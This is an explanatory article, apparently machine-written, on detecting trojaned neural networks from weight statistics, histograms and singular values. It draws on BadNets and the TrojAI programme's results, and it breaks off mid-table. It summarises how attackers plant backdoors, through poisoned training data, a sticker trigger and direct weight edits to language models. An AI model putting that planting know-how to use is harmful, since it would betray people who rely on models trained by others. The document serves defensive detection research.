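# Detecting Trojaned Neural Networks from Weight Statistics and Histograms

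## Trojaned models and the idea of checking weights alone

A trojaned neural network is a model in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour, which many papers call a backdoor. The model works about as well as similar models on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. The risk falls mainly on people who use models that others have trained, whether they paid a company to train the model or downloaded it from a public repository.

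An inspector can search for a trojan by running the model on many inputs. Some detectors instead examine only the weights, the numbers that training produced, without running the model. They summarize the weights in a shorter list of statistics, such as minima, means or histogram counts, and pass that list to a classifier, which returns a probability that the model is trojaned.

### Weights, layers and training

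A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten classes. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some further learned numbers (biases) and applies a simple function to every result. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early demonstration of trojans in image classifiers, write the step as

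aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ stands for the outputs of the previous layer, wᵢ for the weights, bᵢ for the biases and φ for the function. A common choice of φ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The outputs of a ReLU layer are therefore never negative.

The weights of one layer, or of part of a layer, form an array called a weight tensor. The handwritten-digit classifier in *BadNets* has four of them. Its first layer slides 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights across the image, for a total of 400 weights. The second has 32 filters of 16 by 5 by 5 weights, or 12,800. The third connects 512 inputs to 512 neurons with 262,144 weights, and the last connects those neurons to the ten digits with another 5,120. Someone inspecting even this small network has about 280,000 unlabeled numbers to examine.

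Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the outputs on a set of labelled examples move closer to the correct labels. Two training runs with the same architecture and data but different random starts end with quite different weights and roughly equal performance. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on new data. It takes far less computation than training from scratch, and the weights often move only a little.

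### How an attacker plants a trojan

In the scenario that Gu and colleagues study, the customer specifies the architecture and the attacker returns the weights. The attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, so they must encode the trojan in the weights of the specified architecture. Attackers usually do this by poisoning the training data.

Gu and colleagues' best-known example is a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 images. They made copies of stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained the network on clean and poisoned images together. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0%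 for the same network trained without poisoned images. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the output that a trojaned classifier gives when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that f(T(x)) equals the target class, where f is the model, x is a test input and T adds the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A clean model is one trained without a planted trojan.

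An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy that raises no suspicion. A buyer who tests the sign classifier on ordinary photographs measures only the clean accuracy, and 89.3% looks fine. This average masks a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and a rise on warning signs. The buyer can't detect these changes because they have no untrojaned version of the model to compare it with.

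*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a large US government research programme, describes triggers in the form of coloured polygons, colour filters over a whole image, and words or phrases in a text. Some triggers are global and make the model assign inputs of any class to the target class. Others work only on one source class, or only in one part of the image.

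Besides poisoning training data, an attacker with access to a language model can plant a trojan by editing its weights directly. One such method, described by Reese and colleagues, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also lists trojans in software libraries and in hardware. An inspector who reads only the weights is unlikely to detect these, since the weights may be clean.

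*BadNets* contains some early evidence that trojans stored in the weights leave a trace in the network. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, where the trigger appears at many sizes and angles, but they did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image. This is encouraging for weight-only detection, but a major limitation is that the researchers found those neurons by feeding the network triggered images, and an inspector does not have the trigger.

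### The detection task

The inspector receives a model file that may or may not contain a trojan, and nothing that identifies the trigger or the target class. The training data usually stays with whoever trained the model, and the inspector may have no other data to run through it. The inspector must use the file to estimate the probability that the model is trojaned.

No known formula identifies a trojan in an arbitrary set of weights, so researchers usually treat detection as a classification problem in which each example is an entire model. They train a population of models, say a thousand, half clean and half trojaned with various triggers, and label each one. They then reduce every model to the same list of features, train a detector on the features and labels, and test it on held-out models.

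The examples take a lot of computation to produce, because a thousand of them require a thousand training runs. A detector can also learn any difference that separates the two labelled groups, whether or not it comes from the trojan. If the trojaned models in a population are also slightly less accurate, a detector can score well by recognising poor training. Reese and colleagues report that false positives from ordinary misclassification were a major problem throughout their programme. They tried to limit these by releasing only models with high accuracy.

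### AUC and cross-entropy

The results often use AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Cross-entropy measures the probabilities themselves. For N models, with y = 1 for a trojaned model, y = 0 for a clean one and p for the detector's answer, it is

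−(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer, averaged over all models. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5, without using any information about the model, has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69. A detector with a higher cross-entropy does worse than this baseline.

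Values above 0.69 are easy to reach because the penalty for confident mistakes is steep. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 for an answer of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99, and infinite for exactly 1. Competitors in the US programme soon learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1.

A detector can have a good AUC but a poor cross-entropy. Suppose it outputs 0.4 for every trojaned model and 0.3 for every clean one. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1.0. But the cross-entropy on a balanced set is 0.64, barely better than guessing, and a user who called a model trojaned only above 0.5 would miss every trojan. Scores like these are useful for ranking models but unreliable as probabilities.

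### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on weight-only detection comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. A second phase, which began in 2022, added more kinds of model and trojan removal. The final report is dated January 2026. IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, the public description of the programme, gives two reasons for inspecting finished models: training data is now often too large and too public to secure, and many developers build on models found online.

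The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests as a series of rounds. For each detection round, the test team built a population of clean and trojaned models and generally split it into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training models with their labels. It kept the test models on its own servers, where competing teams could submit a detector about every twelve hours and get a score back. Teams could use these scores to gradually tune their detectors to the test models, so NIST kept the holdout set to catch this. Teams submitted their software as a sealed package, which the server ran without a network connection, so no competitor could study a test model by hand.

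The first full round, in 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the goal was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, which is half of ln 2. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.71 each time would score about that. Five submissions that had met the goal on the test models went on to the holdout models, and three met it again.

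Over the whole programme the team built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. They ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion weights. The counts below are totals across all the rounds that Reese and colleagues list for each domain, including two on removing trojans.

| Task domain | Years of the rounds | Models | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020–2024 | 6,790 | naming a synthetic traffic sign |
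| Language tasks | 2021–2023 | 6,882 | judging whether a review is positive |
| Object detection | 2022–2023 | 918 | drawing boxes around objects in a scene |
| Cybersecurity | 2022–2024 | 2,568 | telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones |
| Reinforcement learning | 2023–2024 | 1,912 | steering an agent around lava in a grid |
| Large language models | 2024 | 194 | following written instructions |

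The test team trained models from scratch where it could, so that their weights differed widely even without a trojan. Training object detectors and large language models this way would have taken too many resources, so the team fine-tuned public models instead. Reese and colleagues consider fine-tuned models much easier to analyse from their weights, because an inspector who has the original can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and look for oddities in the difference. The team also supplied fewer models for training detectors over time, to push competitors towards more general methods. One language-model round in 2024 offered twelve, which is little data for a detector that learns from labelled models.

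The programme also changed its main measure from cross-entropy to AUC. In the early rounds, which ranked teams by cross-entropy, teams spent much of their effort calibrating probabilities. In *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, NIST cautions that the cross-entropy scores hold only for the dataset in question and do not measure a detector's general quality.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

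The programme produced two main families of detector. One is weight analysis, which needs the weights and something to compare them with, either a labelled population of similar models or a trusted original. It never runs the suspect model, so it needs no inputs. Once the detector is built, checking a model is usually quick. The result is a score, which doesn't show the inspector what the trigger looks like or directly prove that a trojan exists.

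Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. In a typical version for images, the inspector picks a possible target class and adds the same faint pattern to several clean pictures. The inspector then runs the model and computes gradients, which show how to change each pixel of the pattern to push the output towards that class. After many small changes, the pattern may make the model assign most of the pictures to that class. The inspector repeats the search for other classes and looks for one where an unusually small pattern is enough, since a planted trigger tends to be easier to find than an accidental one.

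Searching for a trigger takes much more computation than checking weights alone, and it requires running the model and usually some clean data. If the search finds a candidate trigger, the inspector can paste it onto new images and count how many change class. This count is far more direct evidence than a weight-based score, but it isn't conclusive. Clean models also have weaknesses that a small pattern can exploit, and these caused many false alarms in TrojAI. A search for a compact patch can also miss a trigger that tints the whole image.

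Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available, and was much less effective on large, complex ones. They suggest first scanning the weights, which takes little compute, to pick out suspicious models, then searching for the trigger only in those.

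## Turning weight tensors into statistics and histograms

A scan of the weights starts by reducing each weight tensor to a few numbers. Most of the formulas treat the tensor as a list of N weights, w₁ to w_N, and ignore each weight's position. The matrix below is a small example to show what affects these numbers. It could hold the weights of a layer with four inputs and three neurons, with one row per neuron.

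```
 0.1   -0.2    0.0    0.3
-0.1    0.2    0.1   -0.3
 0.0    0.1   -0.1    0.9
```

Eleven of the weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and the last is 0.9. An unusually large weight like this could come from a trojan or from ordinary training.

### Extremes, averages and spread

The minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest weights, here −0.3 and 0.9. Each depends on a single weight, so neither reflects how the weights in between are distributed.

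The mean is

m = (1/N) Σ wᵢ

which is 1.0/12, or 0.083, for the example. Changing one weight by d moves the mean by only d/N. In a large tensor the mean therefore responds mainly when many weights shift in the same direction, and it can stay still if increases and decreases cancel out.

The median is the middle weight after sorting. With twelve weights, it is the average of the sixth and seventh, here 0.0 and 0.1, so the median is 0.05. It changes only if the weights near the middle change or some weights cross from one half to the other, so raising the 0.9 to 90 would not affect it.

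The q quantile is the value with a fraction q of the weights below it, so the median is the 0.5 quantile. When no weight falls exactly at that point, software usually interpolates between two weights. In the example, the 0.25 quantile is −0.1 and the 0.75 quantile is 0.125. Each quantile describes a different part of the distribution, so the 0.99 quantile rises when the top few percent of the weights grow, even if the maximum stays the same. A full sorted list of the weights is a very fine set of quantiles.

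The standard deviation measures how far the weights typically lie from the mean:

s = √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − m)²]

The standard deviation is 0.294 here. It grows when weights move away from the mean in either direction, and squaring the deviations gives distant weights extra influence. The weight of 0.9 alone accounts for 64% of the sum of squared deviations.

### Shape and size

Skewness and kurtosis use higher powers of the same distances, measured in standard deviations:

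skewness = (1/N) Σ ((wᵢ − m)/s)³

kurtosis = (1/N) Σ ((wᵢ − m)/s)⁴

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if the longer tail is on the right. It changes when only one tail grows. Kurtosis mainly reflects the tails on either side, and it rises when a few weights lie many standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts the 3 and reports zero. The example has a skewness of 1.52 and a kurtosis of 5.33. Doubling every weight would double the standard deviation but leave skewness and kurtosis the same.

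The L1 and L2 norms measure the overall size of the weights:

L1 = Σ |wᵢ|    L2 = √(Σ wᵢ²)

The L1 and L2 norms are 2.4 and 1.06 for the example. Increasing the magnitude of any weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the L1 norm. The same increase adds more to the L2 norm for a large weight than for a small one. The ratio of L1 to L2 shows how concentrated the weights are. It would be 1 if only one weight were nonzero and √12, or 3.46, if all twelve had the same magnitude. In the example it is 2.27.

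The TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed all of these statistics, but the only quantiles it used were the minimum, median and maximum. It also used the variance, the higher central moments and several matrix properties. Some of these statistics are redundant. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The L2 norm of N weights with mean m and standard deviation s is √(N(m² + s²)), so it adds no information beyond m and s when tensors are the same size. The Frobenius norm, which the programme's final report lists separately, equals the L2 norm.

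### Changing one weight

Replacing the 0.9 with 0.3 makes the last weight look like the others. The table compares the features before and after.

| Feature | With 0.9 | With 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles | −0.1, 0.125 | −0.1, 0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.294 | 0.180 |
| Skewness | 1.52 | −0.16 |
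| Kurtosis | 5.33 | 2.16 |
| L1 norm | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| L2 norm | 1.06 | 0.63 |

Most of the features change because the altered weight is one of only twelve in the tensor. Real tensors are much bigger. Suppose the 262,144 weights between the two 512-unit layers of the *BadNets* digit classifier follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, and someone sets one of them to 0.9. The mean rises by about 0.000003 and the standard deviation by 0.4%, changes too small to detect among the normal differences between training runs. But the maximum jumps to 0.9, and the kurtosis goes from 3 to about 18. A trojan that changes thousands of weights slightly might instead shift the mean or standard deviation without affecting the extremes. The inspector does not know which kind of change to expect, so it makes sense to compute several statistics.

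The inspector also does not know the direction of the change. In their paper on *DeBUGCN*, a detector for image classifiers, Vartak, Hossain and Oates (2025) compared the final-layer weights of one clean and one trojaned model from each of their datasets. In every pair, one model had both a lower minimum and a higher maximum than the other, but that model was sometimes the clean one. The pattern also did not hold across all pairs within a dataset. A simple rule such as "a large maximum means a trojan" would therefore be unreliable.

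### Building a histogram

A histogram describes the distribution in more detail. The inspector chooses a range of values, divides it into intervals called bins and counts the weights in each. With bins of width 0.4 starting at −0.45, the example matrix gives:

- −0.45 to −0.05: 4 weights
- −0.05 to 0.35: 7 weights
- 0.35 to 0.75: 0 weights
- 0.75 to 1.15: 1 weight

The features are the four counts. Changing the 0.9 to 0.3 changes the counts from (4, 7, 0, 1) to (4, 8, 0, 0). Changing the 0.9 to 1.1 instead leaves the counts the same, because 1.1 falls in the same bin, but raises the maximum, mean and standard deviation.

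More bins reveal smaller shifts in the weights, but they also produce more features and noisier counts. The SRI International team used 100 bins in TrojAI. With that many bins, the 400 weights in the first layer of the digit classifier would average four per bin, and chance alone would typically change a count by about two, or 50%. The tensor with 262,144 weights would average about 2,600 per bin, with a typical chance variation of only 2%.

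The histogram's range can be the same for every tensor or depend on the tensor's own minimum and maximum. A fixed range makes counts easy to compare because each bin covers the same values in every tensor. A per-tensor range adapts to layers with very different scales but discards the scale, so doubling every weight leaves the counts unchanged. It also makes every bin depend on the minimum and maximum weights. Four equal bins between −0.3 and 0.9 hold 4, 6, 1 and 1 of the example's weights, counting a weight on a boundary in the higher bin. If the 0.9 becomes 0.3, the bins run from −0.3 to 0.3 and all four counts change, to 2, 2, 5 and 3.

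Outliers cause trouble in both cases. If the range is fixed, a weight of 1.3 lies outside the bins above, and NumPy silently leaves it out of the counts. Outliers may be the most interesting weights for trojan detection, so it is safer to let the first and last bins extend indefinitely. If the range depends on the tensor, an extreme outlier widens the bins so much that most of the other weights can fall into a single bin. If the 0.9 were 9.0, the four bins would hold 11, 0, 0 and 1, and the histogram would contain almost no information about the other eleven weights.

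The inspector can also divide the counts by N to get proportions, which are 0.33, 0.58, 0 and 0.08 for the original bins. If all the models have the same architecture, this only rescales the features. It matters when the tensors differ in size, because a count of 500 is 50% of the weights in a tensor of 1,000 but 0.5% in one of 100,000.

The Perspecta-IUB team, from the company Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington, made two histograms of each tensor, one of the raw weights and one of their absolute values. Changing a weight from 0.9 to −0.9 would alter the raw histogram but not the absolute one. If the raw bins are symmetric around zero, adding each bin to its mirror image also gives an absolute histogram. A separate absolute histogram can have bins half as wide, because the same number of bins covers half the range. The team also computed the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation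 of each tensor. It was looking for weights concentrated at a few values and for extreme outliers, which it considers common in trojaned models.

### Histogram entropy

Entropy reduces a histogram to one number. If pⱼ is the proportion of weights in bin j, then

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where empty bins contribute zero. H is zero if all the weights fall in one bin, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of bins, if they are spread evenly. ICSI included it among its features. It moves when weights become more or less evenly spread across the bins, but it doesn't depend on which bins they occupy, so the counts (4, 7, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 7, 4) have the same entropy.

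Entropy values mean little unless the bins are also specified. In the example with a fixed range, replacing 0.9 with 0.3 lowers the entropy from 0.89 to 0.64, because the weights now occupy two bins instead of three. With the per-tensor range, the same replacement raises the entropy from 1.13 to 1.31.

### How much histograms add

Vartak and colleagues tested whether histogram features improve on simpler statistics. Their detector describes each neuron connected to the final layer using the weights on that neuron's connections. The test used 752 image classifiers from the first TrojAI round, each a ResNet-50 or a DenseNet-121.

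The detector classified 60% of the ResNet test models correctly when it received the individual weights, each neuron's mean, minimum and maximum, and a marker for the neuron's side of the layer. This is slightly worse than always answering "trojaned", since 63% of the ResNet models had a trojan. On the DenseNet models it scored 58%. Adding histograms, as the counts in five bins and the six bin boundaries, raised accuracy to 88% on ResNet and 83% on DenseNet. The histograms gave the detector no new information, since it already had the individual weights, but they seem to have put that information in a form it could use.

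Vartak and colleagues got a different result when they combined the models from both architectures. The histogram features raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, while adding just the sum of each neuron's weights and its number of connections gave 83%. The detector may have learned more from these simple features because it trained on 601 models, compared with 346 and 255 for the separate sets. The histogram features helped most only in the single-architecture sets, though the researchers call them clearly the most important.

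For neurons with the same number of connections, the sum of the weights is the mean multiplied by a constant. Yet adding the sum and the number of connections improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points on each single-architecture set. The difference in scale probably explains this, because the mean of many small positive and negative weights is close to zero, and an input that hardly varies can easily have little effect on a neural network used as a detector. Rescaling every feature to a similar range before training would be a simple precaution.

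### From one tensor to a whole model

The inspector must also choose how many weights go into each statistic. The final report on TrojAI calls a statistic "global" if it covers a whole layer and "local" if it covers a single channel. A channel is one slice of a convolutional layer's weights, such as those applied to the red values of an image or those in one filter.

The second layer of the digit classifier has 32 filters of 400 weights each. Computing five statistics over the whole layer gives five features, and computing them separately for each filter gives 160 local features. If a trojan raised every weight in one filter by 0.032, that filter's mean would rise by the same amount, but the mean of the whole layer would rise by only 0.001. Local features are therefore better at catching a concentrated change, but because there are more of them, a detector needs more labelled models to learn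 from.

The coarsest option is to pool the weights of the entire network. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) compared this with layer-by-layer statistics on a different task, predicting a network's test accuracy from its weights. They trained about 30,000 small networks on grayscale versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One set of features contained the mean, the variance and five quantiles (including the minimum and maximum) of all the weights together. The other contained the same seven statistics computed separately for the weights and biases of each of the four layers, giving 56 numbers in total.

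The researchers measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored 0.914 with the seven whole-network statistics and 0.984 with the 56 layer statistics. They scored 0.970 with all 4,970 individual parameters, so they predicted at least as well from the layer statistics as from the full list. Accuracy probably affects the weights much more broadly than a trojan does, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the same statistics would detect trojans. But the gap between the whole-network and layer scores suggests that pooling all the layers loses useful information.

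To combine the results, the inspector writes them one after another in a fixed order, which computer scientists call concatenation. A well-known example comes from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. According to Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, the Exness team won the detection track by concatenating simple summary statistics of each layer and training simple regression models on them. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, who later reused the winning method, list five statistics per layer: the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. For the example matrix, these are

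(−0.3, 0.9, 0.05, 0.083, 0.294)

Computing the five statistics for each of the digit classifier's four weight tensors would reduce about 280,000 weights to 20 numbers. The 17th number would be the maximum of the last tensor in every model, so a detector could learn which values are typical for it.

This works only if the tensors correspond from one model to the next. Two models with different numbers of layers produce lists of different lengths. SRI handled this by treating each model as an unordered collection of layers, with a 100-bin histogram for each, and building a classifier whose output doesn't depend on layer order. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish an odd histogram in the first layer from the same histogram in the last. SRI considers treating the layers as unordered a strong assumption that may have hurt its results.

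### Hidden-unit permutation

Summary statistics also avoid a problem that affects direct comparisons of weights. The neurons inside a network have no natural order. Consider a network with one hidden layer:

h = φ(W₁x + b₁)    y = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the input, h holds the outputs of the hidden neurons and y is the final output. Because φ acts on each neuron separately, swapping two rows of W₁ and the corresponding biases in b₁ swaps the same two entries of h. Swapping the same two columns of W₂ then restores the original output. In matrix notation, reordering the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P changes W₁ to PW₁, b₁ to Pb₁ and W₂ to W₂Pᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, y stays the same for every input.

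Hidden-unit permutation reorders the neurons in a layer without changing the model's performance. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,000 digits, and training from a random start can end up in any of them. An attacker can also reorder the neurons deliberately. A detector that learned to rely on the weight in row 40, column 7 would probably be reading a different neuron's weight in the next model.

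The minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis, norms, quantiles and histograms of a tensor do not depend on the order of its weights. Swapping the first and last rows of the example moves the 0.9 to the top of the matrix, but every feature keeps its value because the matrix still contains the same twelve weights. The same is true of any shuffle of the weights within a tensor, including shuffles that would completely change what the network computes.

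Local features need more care because, if the inspector concatenates statistics for each filter, the result depends on the order of the filters. Filters inside the network have no fixed order, unlike the red, green and blue inputs of an image model, whose order is set by the image format. The inspector can sort the statistics, summarize them again across filters, or use a classifier that ignores the order. Vartak and colleagues use a graph neural network, which passes information between connected neurons and averages the result.

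They tested this by swapping 1,000 random pairs of neurons in each of their handwritten-digit models. The detector's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.4% on test models and from 96.6% to 80.0% on the models it was trained on. If the detector ignored neuron order, its accuracy should have changed only through random variation between training runs. The test accuracy is still high, but the drop on the training models is hard to explain if the swaps were done correctly.

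### Singular values

Many weight detectors also use singular values. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix A as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions by factors called singular values. For the example, they are 1.005, 0.325 and 0.070. TrojAI teams often call them eigenvalues, although strictly speaking the two are different.

Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix does not change its singular values, so permuting hidden units does not affect them. Rearranging individual weights usually changes the singular values but not the histogram. Singular values can therefore reflect patterns in how the weights are arranged, such as several neurons with similar weights, that the other features do not capture.

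The singular values depend on how the inspector flattens a tensor into a matrix. Reading the twelve example weights row by row into a 2 by 6 matrix gives singular values of 1.015 and 0.300, while the mean, histogram and other basic features stay the same. A convolutional layer with 32 filters of 16 by 5 by 5 weights could become a 32 by 400 matrix with 32 singular values or a 512 by 25 matrix with 25. Either choice is valid, but the inspector has to use the same one for every model.

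Perspecta-IUB used the largest singular values of each convolutional tensor, along with their maximum, minimum and mean. SRI made 100-bin histograms of the singular values. ICSI used the largest values and several summaries, including their sum (the nuclear norm), their entropy and the ratio of the largest to the smallest (the condition number), which is about 14 for the example. These features can take much longer to compute than the basic statistics. ICSI's detector took about 34 hours to check all the models in an object-detection round, where the team extracted many features and computed singular values for many tensors. The detector took less than 50 minutes for each of the six other rounds the team reports.

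## Training a detector on the features, and its results

Once an inspector has reduced every model in a labelled population to the same list of numbers, building the detector is an ordinary classification problem. The data form a table with one row per model, one column per feature and a final column for the label. Training the detector is difficult because the table can have thousands of columns but rarely has more than a few hundred rows, since each row requires a full training run.

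The training set for TrojAI round 12 is typical in size. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022), it contains 120 networks that classify PDF files as malicious or harmless, and half of them have a trojan. Models with different architectures have different tensors, so their feature lists don't line up. Huster, Lin and colleagues train a separate classifier for each architecture in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), though their detector reads individual weights instead of statistics. This solves the problem but leaves each classifier with even fewer networks to train on.

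### Classifiers for small tables

The ICSI team suggests random forests or gradient-boosted trees for its weight statistics, both of which consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts models with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the maximum of the fourth tensor above 0.8?" Its prediction for a model depends on how many of the training models with the same answers had a trojan. A single tree is unstable because removing a few training models can change the first question and everything below it.

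A random forest trains hundreds of decision trees and averages their predictions. It trains each tree on a random sample of the models and chooses each split from a random subset of the features, so the trees make different mistakes. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a setting called the learning rate limits how much each tree changes the prediction.

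Decision trees suit this kind of data because they only check which side of a threshold a value falls on, so it doesn't matter if one feature is a count of 40,000 and another is a mean of 0.0003. They can also ignore useless columns and learn that a large maximum is suspicious in one layer but normal in another, which a single threshold on the maximum can't capture. Training usually takes seconds or minutes, so the inspector can repeat it many times.

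The Perspecta-IUB team used neural networks on its statistics, histograms and singular values. One was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers. Another, InceptionTime, slides filters of several widths along the feature list to find patterns at different scales. The team also tried ROCKET, which is very fast because it applies random filters and trains only a linear classifier on their outputs. Reese and colleagues describe the strengths of each method but don't compare their scores.

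### Cross-validation and calibration

Cross-validation estimates how well a detector will work on new models. The inspector hides some of the labelled models, trains the detector on the rest, scores the hidden ones and repeats this with different splits. Huster and colleagues hide a random 10% of the models and do this 30 times for each candidate setting of their classifier. They choose the setting with the lowest average cross-entropy on the hidden models, then retrain on the full set. Repetition matters because 10% of 120 models is only 12, and a score based on 12 models depends heavily on which ones were hidden.

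The inspector should repeat the feature selection within each cross-validation split, using only the labels of the training models. A common mistake is to select the most promising features with all the labels before cross-validating. The held-out models then influence the detector, and the estimate of its performance will be too optimistic.

The last step is to turn the classifier's score into a usable probability. One option is to fit a smooth curve that maps scores on the hidden models to the share of those models that had a trojan. A cruder option is to keep the detector from giving probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

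Suppose a test set has ten trojaned and ten clean models. A detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for nineteen of them, but it gives one clean model a 0.999999 probability of having a trojan. That model ranks above all ten trojaned ones, so 10 of the 100 trojaned-clean pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.90. Each correct prediction adds about 0.05 to the total cross-entropy and the mistake adds 13.8, so the average is 0.74, worse than predicting 0.5 every time. Capping all probabilities at 0.96 would lower the average cross-entropy to 0.21 and leave the AUC at 0.90.

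A detector that ranks most models well can therefore have a high AUC but a poor cross-entropy if it makes a few confident mistakes. A detector can also have a better cross-entropy than another but a lower AUC. In round 12, one team submitted a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92. This was risky because an output of 0 for a trojaned model carries an infinite penalty, but the detector had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. On a balanced test set, these scores fit a detector that output 0.92 for every trojaned model and for about 8% of the clean ones. Another of the team's submissions, with a wider spread of outputs, had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244 but the best AUC of the round, 0.992. The second detector would be more useful for deciding which models to inspect first.

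### ICSI's results with weight statistics

ICSI applied its pipeline to seven consecutive TrojAI rounds. The runtime is the total for evaluating all the models in a round.

| Round | Task | Runtime (minutes) | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware, first round | 10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 2,059 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning, first round | 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
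| 15 | Language processing | 50 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning, second round | 17 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware, second round | 12 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware, third round | 9 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

These are strong results for a method that never runs the suspect model. In five of the seven rounds, the detector ranked at least 95% of pairs correctly, and the models in those rounds performed tasks as different as reading text and steering an agent through a grid.

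The detectors did much worse in the two weak rounds, 13 and 18, where they put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. The round 13 detector was only slightly better, at 0.64, and the round 18 detector was well above that baseline, at 0.97, although it still ranked models better than chance. ICSI attributes its high cross-entropies to occasional mistakes made with high confidence.

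Round 13 was hard for other weight-based detectors too. Huster and colleagues' detector had an AUC of at least 0.96 on four other rounds but 0.52 on round 13, and they report that the round's training and test models came from different distributions. Round 18 probably used a February 2024 set of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks for recognising botnet traffic, described in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. These networks are far larger than the PDF classifiers of round 12, which may have made their trojans harder to find.

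ICSI's cross-entropy of 0.09 in round 15 looks too low for its AUC of 0.95. On a balanced test set, that AUC implies a cross-entropy of at least about 0.10, so 0.09 is possible only with favourable rounding or an unbalanced set. The best competing detector that Huster and colleagues list for the same round had an AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy of 0.34. ICSI's AUC is in line with those of other detectors in that round, so it is probably more reliable than the cross-entropy.

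It is also unclear how much of this performance comes from simple statistics such as minima and means, because ICSI's full feature set includes singular values. Reese and colleagues confirm that the detector used singular values in round 13 but don't specify the features for the other rounds, so any of the seven scores may depend partly on them. Singular values are quick to compute for small matrices, so the short runtimes don't rule them out. Round 13, the only round where their use is confirmed, had one of the two lowest scores, but that could easily be due to the mismatch between its training and test models.

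### SRI's histograms and learned features

SRI's detector is a neural network that takes two 100-bin histograms for each layer of a model, one of the layer's weights and one of its singular values. It treats the layers as an unordered set. It processes every layer's histograms in the same way, combines each layer's result with an average over all the layers, and averages again at the end.

SRI also tested a network that learned its own features from the raw weights. The table shows the team's leaderboard scores for both approaches.

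| Round | Features | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, January 2022 | Histograms | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Histograms | 0.88 | 0.45 |
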